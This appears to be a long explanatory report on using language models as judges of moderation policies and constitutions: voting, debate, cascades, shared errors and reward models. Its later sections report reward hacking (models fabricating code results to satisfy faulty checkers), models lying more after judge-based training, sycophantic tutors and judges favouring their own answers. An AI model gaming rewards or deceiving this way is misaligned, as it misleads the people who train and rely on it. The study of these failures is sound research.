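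The differences were largest on essays by people learning English, where judging all the criteria together rather than one at a time raised accuracy by about six points for Luna and Gemini. Both methods showed the models the whole essay, so the gain didn't come from reading more of it. Luna and Gemini graded more harshly than the human raters, but slightly less so when they saw all the criteria. If the same happens with policies, a judge may flag more text when it sees one rule at a time.

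As with the edited Spotify policies, two methods can have similar accuracy but produce different verdicts. Luna changed 24% of its verdicts between the two methods, compared with 14% when the same requests were repeated on a sample of the texts.

Other studies give mixed results:

- *Thomson* (2026) reports that, for legal answers, separate criteria drawn from a reference answer brought a judge much closer to four legal experts than a single overall score did. The overall score's correlation with the experts was only about 0.35.
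- Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, found that using checklists selectively tended to help when a model compared two answers, but helped less consistently when it scored one answer. A policy verdict is more like scoring one answer.
- In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical questions, a fixed checklist raised the correlation between model judges from 0.35 to 0.82. The benchmark left agreement with human experts for later work.
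- Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, found that presenting a rubric as a list slightly lowered agreement between five judges on two datasets.

Han and Kim next had a model rewrite the listed criteria that the judges disagreed about most. On news summaries, the judges then agreed with one another noticeably more, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. This suggests caution about the biomedical result, because a checklist may make judges more consistent without bringing them closer to what people would decide.

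Accuracy also depends on which text the judge splits into claims. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, had models decide whether a reference text fully supported, partly supported or did not support an answer. On one dataset, the partly supported answers covered only half of the reference. Checking each claim in the answer was 7 to 16 points less accurate than an overall judgment, because every claim could be correct while half the content was missing. Checking whether the answer covered each claim in the reference was 12 to 21 points more accurate than an overall judgment and used about 28% more tokens. The labels favored this second method because they depended on completeness, which it checks directly. On 60 examples that a person had labeled more loosely, checking each claim in the answer did slightly better than an overall judgment.

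For moderation, this suggests splitting the policy rather than the post. If a rule requires a warning, a judge that checks each sentence of the post may find nothing wrong with any of them, even when the warning is missing. Starting from the rule makes the judge look for the warning.

### Calls, cost and delay

Judging each rule in a separate call takes between 16 and 33 calls per conversation for an average SafePyramid policy, compared with one call for judging the whole policy at once. A forum with 30 rules and 200 posts a day would make 6,000 calls a day.

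Cost rises more slowly than the number of requests. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, separate questions took 4.9 times as many requests but cost about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek. This is probably because the models wrote an explanation for every criterion either way, and output was the main expense. Each prompt put the criterion before the text, so Luna's requests shared little more than a standard opening, and the researchers paid full price for the text almost every time. Putting the text first and the question last could reduce the cost further with providers that charge less for repeated openings.

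The calls can run in parallel, so the wait depends on the slowest one. As with false positives, the chance of at least one slow call grows with the number of questions. If 1% of calls take longer than two seconds and delays are independent, about 26% of texts checked with 30 questions will take longer than two seconds. A small guard model can keep the wait short. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) describes one with 4 billion parameters that checks AI agents' actions against a policy in 22.5 milliseconds, so even 30 checks in a row would take less than a second.

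An operator can also get separate answers from one call. Feng and colleagues' AdaGuard returns a verdict on every rule in a list but can write out its reasoning only for the rules it predicts will be difficult, which saves tokens and time. Jev also answers every question about a text in one request, and it cost about a twenty-ninth as much as Luna with separate calls. In 27 comparisons with the three language models, Jev was significantly more accurate in four and less accurate in four.

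### When an overall judgment is better

Splitting a policy works best when each rule has a clear answer of its own, and less well when several weak signs matter only in combination. For example, an email with an urgent tone, a link and an unfamiliar sender may be phishing or a genuine message from a new doctor's surgery. Flagging emails with any one of these signs would catch many genuine ones, while requiring all three would miss phishing that appears to come from a friend. The operator could weight the signs, but choosing good weights takes labelled examples, and a single question about the whole email may work as well.

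Harassment can build up in the same way. Five mildly rude replies to one member may each pass but together drive the member away. The small guard in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* mostly erred by missing violations, often of limits that apply to several actions combined or of rules that apply only under certain conditions. For rules like these, the question should cover the whole thread or series of actions.

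An operator can also ask one question about the whole policy, and send a post to a moderator when the answer conflicts with the verdict from the separate questions. This suits short policies better, because the two verdicts conflicted much more often on long lists in the test that used OpenAI's model specification.

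## Combining several judges

Asking a model about each rule and then about the whole policy gives the operator two judgments, but both come from the same model. The operator can also run a model several times, take a vote among different models, have models debate before one of them decides, or have a cheap model pass hard cases to a stronger one. Each method removes a different kind of mistake, but none can correct a mistake that every judge makes.

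### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose the asthma forum uses nine judges that are each right about 80% of posts, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when at least five judges are right. The probability that exactly j judges are right is C(9, j) × 0.8ʲ × 0.2⁹⁻ʲ, and adding this up for j from 5 to 9 gives 0.98. With five such judges, the majority would be right about 94% of the time.

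The same arithmetic that lets a vote correct occasional mistakes makes it less accurate than a single judge on posts that most judges misread, because a vote favours the more common verdict. If each judge recognises only 40% of the offers that members hide in long stories, a majority of nine will find about 27% of them.

The forum doesn't have to use a simple majority. With three independent judges that each have a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, the choice of rule has a large effect:

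| Flag the post if | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any judge flags it | 99.9% | 14.3% |
| At least two judges flag it | 97.2% | 0.7% |
| All three judges flag it | 72.9% | 0.01% |

When judges share a bias, a rule that favours the minority may work better than a majority vote. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models checked whether other models' outputs were valid, and they accepted invalid ones too readily. The largest error was 17.6% for the worst single model and still 14.8% for a majority vote. The researchers propose a "minority veto", which rejects an output if a few judges vote "invalid". Missing replies caused much of the majority vote's error, which fell to 4.8% once the researchers had recovered most of them. A forum that uses a vote therefore needs a rule for judges that return no readable answer.

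### Repeated runs of one model

Running the same model several times and taking the majority verdict reduces rerun noise. If a model flags a post in 60% of runs, a majority of nine runs will flag it about 73% of the time. But a misreading that appears in most runs will survive the vote. Voting also helps little when rerun noise is already low, as Claude Haiku 4.5's was in the main test of policy wording. At Meta, the gains stopped after four answers.

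An operator can also vary the prompt between runs. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), a small Llama model classified about 2.5 million chatbot outputs under three versions of a prompt. All three verdicts matched for 75% of outputs, with an average kappa of 0.75 between versions. Matches were more common for outputs that complied with a request (80%) than for refusals (62%). These figures measure consistency, so they don't show whether a vote among the versions would be more accurate than a single version.

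Pinterest also uses reruns to check its daily estimate of how much of what users see violates its policies. When the estimate jumps, Dobi and colleagues rerun the labelling on the same posts and have policy experts check the flagged posts that affect the estimate most. This helps them tell a real rise in violations from a labelling error.

### Shared errors and the effective number of judges

Even judges that use different models, rather than repeated runs of one model, often fail on the same items. The average correlation between pairs of judges, r, measures this overlap, with each judge scored 1 on the items it gets wrong and 0 on the others. It is 0 if the judges' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make mistakes on the same items.

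If each score has variance v, the average of k judges' scores has variance v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The average of n independent judges' scores has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of judges*:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

As k grows, n_eff approaches 1/r, so adding judges of the same kind soon stops helping.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated r for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the most common answer among 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. Five of the models would have been worth 1.96.

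Kohli repeated the test on three other datasets:

| Task | Effective number of judges | Majority of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Relation between two sentences (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| More plausible of two explanations (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Better of two chatbot answers (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

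The best single judge matched or beat the vote each time. But an operator needs labelled examples to know which judge is best, and using the same items to pick the best judge and to score it slightly inflates its score.

Using models from different companies helped only slightly. The average correlation was 0.44 for models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families. Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair, at 0.60. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the effective number to 1.94. Giving more accurate models more weight raised the vote's accuracy on the main test by only 0.2 points.

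Some of this correlation comes from the items, since a confusing sentence misleads people and models alike. When Kohli drew ten human answers at random for each item, they were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, although nothing linked them except the item. An effective number of votes well below k is therefore normal. The models' figure was about half the human one, which suggests that the models also share mistakes that people don't.

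### More accurate judges can share more of their errors

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, on choosing the better of two chatbot answers. On 1,133 pairs from RewardBench, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.206, which made the ten equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human preferences about safety, they were equivalent to 2.89.

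The researchers also tested three much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On a subset of the RewardBench pairs, the models were right 92% of the time on average, but their error correlation was 0.56, making the three equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, about one point better than the average model. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the average model scored 71% and the majority vote 68%.

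A panel with more independent judges isn't always more accurate. Combining six strong models with five small ones raised the effective number of independent judges to 3.83 on RewardBench, but the majority vote of all eleven scored 91.5%, less than the three strong models scored alone. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the strong models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel did best, at 71.3%.

Shared errors also matter when an operator compares two systems. If ten judges vote on 100 pairs of answers, the operator should count 100 observations rather than 1,000. Hossain and colleagues tested both ways of counting on repeated samples from one part of RewardBench. They found a statistically significant difference in 79% of the samples when they counted every vote, and in 52% when they counted each pair once. The asthma forum should likewise count posts rather than votes if it uses a panel to compare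 two versions of its policy.

### How far this carries over to policy judgments

The judges in these two studies compared sentences or chatbot answers and had no written policy to apply. The formula works for any task, but the values 2.18 and 3.51 are specific to the models and datasets tested, and a panel that judges forum posts could have a higher or lower value.

Kohli's items were also harder than ordinary traffic. A third came from those on which people disagreed most, where the "correct" label may be just the more popular of two reasonable answers. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges, so ambiguity can't explain most of the overlap.

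Work closer to moderation shows signs of the same problem. Averaging the scores of four judges did little to improve their judgments of chatbot answers produced under attack. A committee of three recent models found only one of five policy violations in AI agents' actions. A shared sense of what is harmful could easily produce such errors, because the models would fill gaps in the policy with similar assumptions.

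A forum can estimate its own figure by running its judges on labelled posts. Kohli's estimate stabilised after about 200 items, but the models in that study were wrong on roughly a third of them. A forum whose judges err on 3% of posts would see only about six mistakes per judge in 200 posts, too few to measure a correlation well. It would need a larger sample or one with more difficult posts.

### Measured gains from voting

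Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, tested voting on a task much closer to moderation. They collected nearly 100,000 posts from X about the 2024 American election and gave six models short definitions to use in labelling each post for conspiracy claims, hate speech, speculation, sensationalism and satire. For 1,000 of the posts, they compared the models' labels with the majority view of three crowd workers.

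The table shows kappa against the crowd's majority for three of the categories. The averages for single models are calculated from the published scores.

| | Average single model | Best single model | Average vote of three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Hate speech | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Speculation | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.31 |

A three-model vote usually beat a typical single model but rarely beat the best one. Voting is therefore useful when an operator doesn't know which model suits a category. For hate speech, for example, GPT-4o was the best single model, while the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro was the worst, with a score of 0.28. Votes of five models agreed with people slightly less than votes of three. The published single-model scores for sensationalism and satire are identical, which is probably a mistake, so we can't tell whether voting helped in those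 categories.

The best vote for conspiracy claims combined GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the small Llama 3.1. It reached a kappa of 0.65, which was 0.03 higher than GPT-4o alone, and cost only slightly more, at about $1.65 per 1,000 posts compared with $1.43. For speculation, the best vote reached 0.36 and cost about $10.57, while Llama 3.1 alone reached 0.37 for $0.17. Wang and colleagues chose the best combinations using the same posts they scored them on, so the gains would probably be smaller on new posts.

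The crowd's labels also limit what this test can show, because pairs of workers agreed at a kappa of only 0.43 on conspiracy claims, 0.32 on hate speech and 0.21 on speculation. The test also used models from 2024 and 2025, and its definitions were much shorter than a platform's policy.

In the software benchmark *SLR-Eval*, three current models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) each judged every yes/no criterion three times. On 852 criteria, a single judgment agreed with one human reviewer 91.3% of the time and with the other 88.5%. The majority of the nine judgments agreed with them 92.4% and 89.7% of the time. Using nine times as many judgments therefore raised agreement with each reviewer by just over one percentage point, or about ten criteria.

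In most of the remaining disagreements, the panel was stricter than the reviewer. This was true of 55 of its 65 disagreements with one reviewer and 86 of its 88 with the other. More votes can't correct a tendency the judges share, but a clearer instruction about what counts as meeting a criterion might.

### Debate between models

In a debate, a judge that overlooked something can correct its mistake when another model points it out, which can't happen in a vote because the judges never see one another's reasons.

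*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests debate as a way to judge whether chatbot answers to harmful requests are unsafe. A critic argues that the answer is unsafe, a defender argues that it isn't, and a judge reads the exchange and decides. In the main version, the same small model, Qwen3-14B, fills all three roles. The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with human labels from a set of 11,100 answers.

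| | Kappa with human labels | Cost per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| No debate | 0.571 | $0.12 |
| One round | 0.696 | $0.29 |
| Three rounds | 0.733 | $0.41 |
| Five rounds | 0.722 | $0.47 |
| GPT-4o, a single judgment | 0.759 | $0.90 |

One round of debate produced roughly three quarters of the gain, and more than three rounds slightly reduced agreement. Three rounds cost 3.3 times as much as no debate but less than half as much as GPT-4o, which still did better.

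The gain is large compared with those from voting, but the experiment doesn't establish that the debate caused it. Lin and colleagues didn't compare the debate with a vote among several independent runs using the same amount of computation, or with a single run given longer to reason. Their labelling procedure may also have favoured GPT-4o slightly. People rechecked a label when the first human score and the scores from GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model were far apart, so mistakes that GPT-4o shared with the first person were more likely to remain. The judges applied a general safety rubric, so the result is only indirect evidence about judging text against a forum's own rules.

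Debate can also do worse than a good judge working alone. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models on problems with definite answers, every debate scored 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points below its strongest member. The best three-model vote beat the best single judge by 0.06 points. These results are consistent with those of Lin and colleagues, who compared a debating model with the same model working alone. An operator who already has a strong judge should compare any debate with that judge alone.

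### Why unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks

In Kohli's main test, all nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, the expected rate would have been about 0.02%.

Suppose two judges on the forum each have a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, and 2.7% of posts break the rules. A flag from one judge is right about 56% of the time. If the judges' mistakes are independent, a post that both flag is a real violation 98% of the time. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5 among both violating and acceptable posts, that share falls to 70%. The second judge still helps, but the forum would be wrong to remove posts automatically on the assumption that two flags are nearly always right.

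Judges can also agree often just because most texts are acceptable. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports a case in which Gemma gave the same safety verdict as other judges about 85% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.02.

### Using disagreement to find cases for review

Disagreement among judges can help identify items for people to review, even when the majority vote isn't much more accurate than one judge. In Kohli's test, the vote was right on 91% of the unanimous items and 63% of the others. People reviewing every item on which the judges disagreed would have seen about 250 of the vote's 280 mistakes, but they would have had to review 681 of the 1,000 items. The judges would probably disagree much less often on ordinary posts, which would make this kind of review practical.

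In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), two model judges checked whether AI tutors gave in too readily to students. The researchers reviewed all 530 cases on which the judges disagreed and decided that 520 were violations. For that task, flagging a case whenever either judge did would have been far better than deciding the disagreements at random. The reviewers knew which cases the judges had disagreed about, which may have influenced them.

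The researchers also checked 100 randomly chosen cases on which the judges agreed, and found 10 violations that both had passed. A forum that reviews only disagreements would miss such mistakes, so it should also send moderators a small random sample of the posts on which its judges agree.

### Passing hard cases to a stronger judge

In a *cascade*, a cheap judge decides the easy cases and passes the rest to a stronger, more expensive one. If the cheap judge costs c per post, the strong one costs C, and the cheap judge passes on a share s of posts, the average cost per post is c + sC. If the cheap judge costs a tenth as much as the strong one and passes on 10% of posts, the cascade costs a fifth as much as using the strong judge for every post. If it passes on 62%, the cascade costs nearly three quarters as much.

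A cascade can correct the first judge's mistakes only in the cases that judge passes on to the stronger model. If the first judge confidently clears 20% of violations, the cascade's recall can't exceed 80%, however good the stronger model is.

*GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes a cascade for screening chatbot traffic, in which a classifier with 147 million parameters passes uncertain cases to a model with 8 billion. At one confidence threshold, the classifier passed on 43% of prompts and 35% of responses, and the F1 scores for unsafe text were 0.77 on prompts and 0.65 on responses. Raising the threshold improved the scores to 0.81 and 0.70, but sent 62% of prompts and 58% of responses to the larger model.

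The savings can be much larger when the cheap judge is already good. In tests on rubrics rather than policies, Rao and Callison-Burch found that a cascade could match the best language-model judge at less than half its cost on seven sets of texts. On one set, it needed 5.6% of the cost. One cascade on that set had the same accuracy as the decision model Jev alone, so the stronger model did not improve accuracy.

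A cascade can work without sending every case to another model, partly because the other models shared nearly all of Jev's most confident mistakes. Passing those cases on would have cost more and corrected few of them. Correcting shared mistakes like these requires a person or a change to the policy.

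## Judging model answers against a constitution for training

Mistakes that judges share matter even more when laboratories use the verdicts to train other models.

### From a written principle to a trained model

Anthropic introduced the method in 2022 as Constitutional AI. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) summarises it as training models to criticise and revise their own answers against a charter of principles. Suppose the asthma forum wants to train its chatbot on the principle that it shouldn't encourage people to share prescription medicines. A user writes that their inhaler has run out and asks whether they can borrow their sister's.

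In the first stage, the model drafts an answer, for example, that borrowing an inhaler is fine if the two inhalers are the same colour. The developers then show the model the principle and ask it to criticise and rewrite the draft. The revision might direct the user to a pharmacy that is open on Sundays. They then train the model to give answers like the revised one on the first attempt.

In the second stage, the model writes two answers to each question and a judge picks the one that fits the principle better. Anthropic worded its 2023 constitution for this step, with instructions such as "please choose the response that is ...", as *Living constitutions* (2026) points out. The developers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a score r. In the standard formula, the probability that the judge prefers answer A to answer B is

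1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the judge picks the pharmacy answer in 80% of comparisons like this one, the reward model learns to score that answer ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, above the other. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the judge also tends to pick any answer that mentions a pharmacist, the reward model learns to score those answers higher too, and the chatbot may start mentioning pharmacists everywhere.

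Laboratories have since extended the method. In January 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude uses its constitution to produce training data, including conversations where the constitution might matter, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers. Other developers leave out the reward model. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check each answer against a constitution of five rules and used its verdict directly as the reward for training one of OpenAI's open models.

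Developers can also have the judge grade narrower rules one at a time. OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards (2024) split safety into small statements that a model checks separately. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes how such yes/no verdicts become a reward. Each criterion has a weight, and the reward is the weight of the criteria the answer meets divided by the total weight. If the forum gave a weight of 3 to not encouraging sharing, 1 to naming an open pharmacy and 1 to listing the signs of an emergency, an answer that met only the first two would get a reward of 4/5, or 0.8.

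### Three judges and OpenAI's whole specification

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested how consistently models judge answers against a complete specification. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's specification. Across 5,000 answers, Claude flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Claude and o3 gave the same verdict on 67.5% of answers, Claude and Gemini on 72.4%, and o3 and Gemini on 76.8%.

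On average, two judges agreed on 72.3% of answers. Random labels at the same average flagging rate would have agreed on 52%, so Fleiss's kappa was only 0.42. Replacing one judge with another would change the verdict on 23% to 32% of answers, depending on the pair.

However, the researchers designed the questions to be difficult. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in conversation, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had models write questions that force a choice between the two values in a pair. They also wrote versions in which the user clearly leans one way. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will cut IT costs by half. The full collection has more than 410,000 questions, and for many tests they selected those on which different models' answers diverged most.

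The 5,000 answers seem to come at least partly from that harder selection. The agreement figures imply that two or more judges flagged at least 26% of them. In a random sample of 1,000 questions, a majority of the judges flagged at least one of the five models' answers on only 23.9% of the questions.

In one case where the judges disagreed, a parent had asked a chatbot for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot supplied a detailed outline of other topics. o3 judged that the answer complied because the request was allowed and the outline contained no false statements. Claude found a violation because the specification asks for factual accuracy and the outline deliberately left out two well-established theories. The judges agreed on what the answer contained but not on whether an omission can make an answer inaccurate.

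Claude wasn't always the stricter judge. When a chatbot explained how a bank might assess loans, Claude accepted the explanation as educational, while o3 judged that it needed a disclaimer that it wasn't professional financial advice. Correcting for each judge's average strictness would therefore remove only some of the disagreements.

### Why other studies found more agreement

*EUDAIMONIA* tests whether chatbots flatter users, pretend to be human or encourage dependence. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with people more often than the stress test's judges agreed with one another. *Specalign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns OpenAI's specification into training data. Agreement was higher still in that study, where two people mostly accepted a model judge's scores for rule compliance.

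| Comparison | What the judge applies | Items | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress test: three models with one another | Whole specification | 5,000 | 72% | 0.42 |
| *EUDAIMONIA*: three models with one another | One rule | 89,866 | 80% | 0.59 |
| *EUDAIMONIA*: Claude Opus 4.6 with people | One rule | 90 | 86.7% | 0.71 |
| *EUDAIMONIA*: Claude Opus 4.6 with people, new items | One rule | 180 | 82.2% | 0.65 |
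| SpecAlign: model judge with people | 8 to 13 rules, scored one by one | about 64 | 96.9% | – |

Little of the gap comes from comparing models with people rather than with other models. The three judges in the second row come from the same companies as those in the stress test, and violations were about as common, but their kappa was 0.59. Claude's agreement with people was higher partly because the researchers had revised the rules until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading. GPT-5.4 applied the same rules to the 180 new items and agreed with people only 71.7% of the time (kappa 0.44).

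Small samples matter more. Claude's agreement fell by 4.5 percentage points between the two checks, which could easily be due to chance. The second check also gave all nine rules equal weight, while some rules contributed few items to the first check. The SpecAlign percentages are consistent with 62 matches out of 64, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 89% to 99%.

A more serious weakness of the SpecAlign check is that the two people saw the judge's scores and said whether they agreed, which makes agreement more likely than if they had labelled the answers independently. Wang and colleagues report a separate kappa of 0.91 for their training data, but that data consists of pairs in which one answer is supposed to comply and the other to violate. One of the three raters was GPT-5.2, which had also been the safety judge when the pairs were made, according to the paper's cost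 breakdown.

The remaining explanations, contested questions and a long specification, probably both lowered agreement in the stress test. Careful readers disagree about questions that set two values against each other, and a judge given the whole document must also decide which passages apply. Comparing the studies can't separate the two effects, because the stress test had both difficulties and *EUDAIMONIA* had neither. The stress test also used older models as judges. Having the same judges assess the same 5,000 answers with only the relevant rule in the prompt would help separate the two effects.

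Judges would probably agree more often on everyday questions than you would expect from a kappa of 0.42. But training data can also include difficult cases, which SpecAlign searches for by having one model write prompts intended to make another break a rule.

### When a wrong verdict becomes training data

One SpecAlign example tests the rule "Display big-picture thinking that helps the user accomplish long-term goals." A donor offers to rescue a struggling clinic if a private client is treated first, and the user asks what the clinic's director should do. The answer recommends treating patients by medical need and considering the long-term effects on community trust and the clinic's mission. The judge, which was instructed to flag doubtful cases, called this a violation because the answer didn't set out an explicit long-term strategy. An answer judged to be a violation becomes the rejected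 half of a training pair, so training would discourage a reasonable reply.

The effect of many such pairs depends on whether the mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose they don't, and the judge passes a violating answer with probability a and fails a compliant one with probability b, whatever else the answers contain. If a pass gives a reward of 1 and a fail gives 0, compliant answers average 1 − b and violating ones average a, a difference of 1 − a − b. With both error rates at 20%, the difference is 0.6, compared with 1 for a perfect judge. Compliant answers still get a higher average reward, so training moves in the right direction, but more slowly.

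Now suppose the judge always passes answers that mention a pharmacist. If 1% of the chatbot's answers mention one at first, and 40% of those violate the principle, this flaw produces errors on 0.4% of answers. A test on a few hundred answers could easily miss it. But mentioning a pharmacist guarantees the full reward, so training can lead the chatbot to mention one in nearly every answer, including answers that tell people to share inhalers.

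A bias that affects every answer equally is less harmful. Common training methods score each answer as (r − μ)/σ, where r is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for several answers to the same question, so adding 0.1 to every reward leaves the scores unchanged. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and defines *reward hacking* as growth in the bias term during training. The bias term can grow this way only if it depends on something the model can change.

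### Experiments with faulty judges

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues planted errors in a program that checked arithmetic, then used it to train small models. Random errors slowed learning but hardly affected the final result. The same was true when the checker wrongly failed correct answers in a particular format, because the models stopped using that format.

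Consistent false positives did more harm. When the checker passed every answer containing the word "Certainly", performance plateaued below its normal level. When the word was "python", performance fell almost to zero, because the models began writing Python-like code followed by made-up results. The checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict which outcome would follow. The researchers could control the errors exactly because the tasks were arithmetic, but a constitution judge's mistakes are probably more complex than passing every answer that contains a certain word.

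*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, finds broadly the same pattern but adds that random errors can also lower the final result when the amount of training is fixed. It reports that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test only roughly predicts how well it will train a model. In one case, a far more accurate checker improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested real model judges on medical and science rubrics by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with either GPT-4o mini or gpt-oss-120b as the judge. Before training, GPT-4o mini agreed with the majority of three stronger models on 83% of the medical criteria, and gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92%. During training, the researchers calculated the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected.

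| Share of new credits rejected | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini as judge | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b as judge | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Part of the rise could come from the judge's ordinary mistakes, which account for a larger share of new credits as the model runs out of real improvements to make. But with GPT-4o mini as judge, the model's answers also got worse on HealthBench, a separate medical test. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With gpt-oss-120b as judge, the score was still improving at the end.

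Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes, though GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, inferred claims that the answer never stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the required point. A developer could prevent some mistakes of the first kind by splitting compound criteria into separate ones.

There is less evidence about judges that apply a constitution. In the experiment by Khursheed and colleagues, the models lied less on factual questions after the first stages of training. After the stage that used the constitution judge's rewards, they lied almost as often as they had originally, even though honesty was one of the five rules. The experiment doesn't show whether errors by the judge caused the reversal, but it shows that rewarding answers a judge approves of may not produce the behaviour the rules describe.

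*Judging the Judges* (2026) uses several judges for the reward but acknowledges that this does not remove the biases they share. It also warns that discarding answers on which the judges disagree could remove cases where only one judge correctly spotted a safety problem.

### Judges and answers from their own family

A judge may also favour its own answers or those of related models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models grade their own and one another's answers on criteria that software could check. For criteria that an answer had failed, they compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own answers with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models.

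On programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely to pass its own failures, and GPT-5 was 20 times as likely. GPT-5 got 97% of these verdicts right overall, so its ratio compares two fairly low error rates. A model that misunderstands a problem may write faulty code and then approve it because of the same misunderstanding, without any favouritism. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, most judges' ratios were only slightly above 1.

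On HealthBench, whose criteria are more subjective, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference could shift a model's score by up to 10 points, although some judges were harder on their own answers than on others'. In a separate medical study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked their own family's answers 1.27 places higher than other judges ranked the same answers. This preference was nearly the same with or without the written criteria.

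The effect was smaller in *EUDAIMONIA*, where judges answered a yes/no question about one rule. Compared with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 was about 4 percentage points more lenient towards Claude Opus models than its general leniency would explain. All three judges still ranked the 26 chatbots in nearly the same order.

These results matter most when a developer compares different models or trains on a mixture of their answers. If every answer to a question comes from the same model, a judge that favours them all equally does not change their ranking. But a judge that misses the same mistakes as the model will still reward answers that contain them.

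### Broad principles or specific rules

Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a list of separate principles, while its 2026 replacement explains the company's reasons at length. Anthropic argues that a model needs to understand why it should behave in a certain way to use good judgment in new situations, and that rules can give poor results in unforeseen cases. It also says that specific rules make behaviour more predictable and easier to test, and it keeps a few absolute rules for the most serious dangers, such as helping with a biological attack.

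In 2023, Anthropic researchers found that large models trained on a single broad principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", became generally harmless, although longer lists gave finer control over particular harms. Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to explain the reasons for rules. Khursheed and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which explanations helped, including one where they made models less likely to reinterpret a rule to excuse breaking it. In their own experiment, they gave models the same five rules with no reason, with the reason that the constitution required them, or with reasons based on American interests. Honesty and misbehaviour differed little between the three versions. The American reasons were rather artificial, however. One told the model to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. More convincing reasons might have had a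 larger effect.

The main evidence for specific rules is that judges can apply some of them very consistently. In the second *EUDAIMONIA* check, Claude agreed with people 97.5% of the time on whether a chatbot had invented a personal life for itself, but only 70% of the time on whether it had flattered the user. People agreed with one another about flattery 90% of the time, so the rule was clear enough for them. Claude had more trouble deciding how much praise a user's message deserved. Broader principles can be harder still to apply, such as the rule about humanity's benefit, on which five open models often disagreed.

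But an answer can satisfy a list of specific rules and still be worse overall. Mahmoud and colleagues found this even after training with the stronger judge. Models that graded by the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while models that judged overall quality without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubric rewarded, but also less accurate, concise and relevant.

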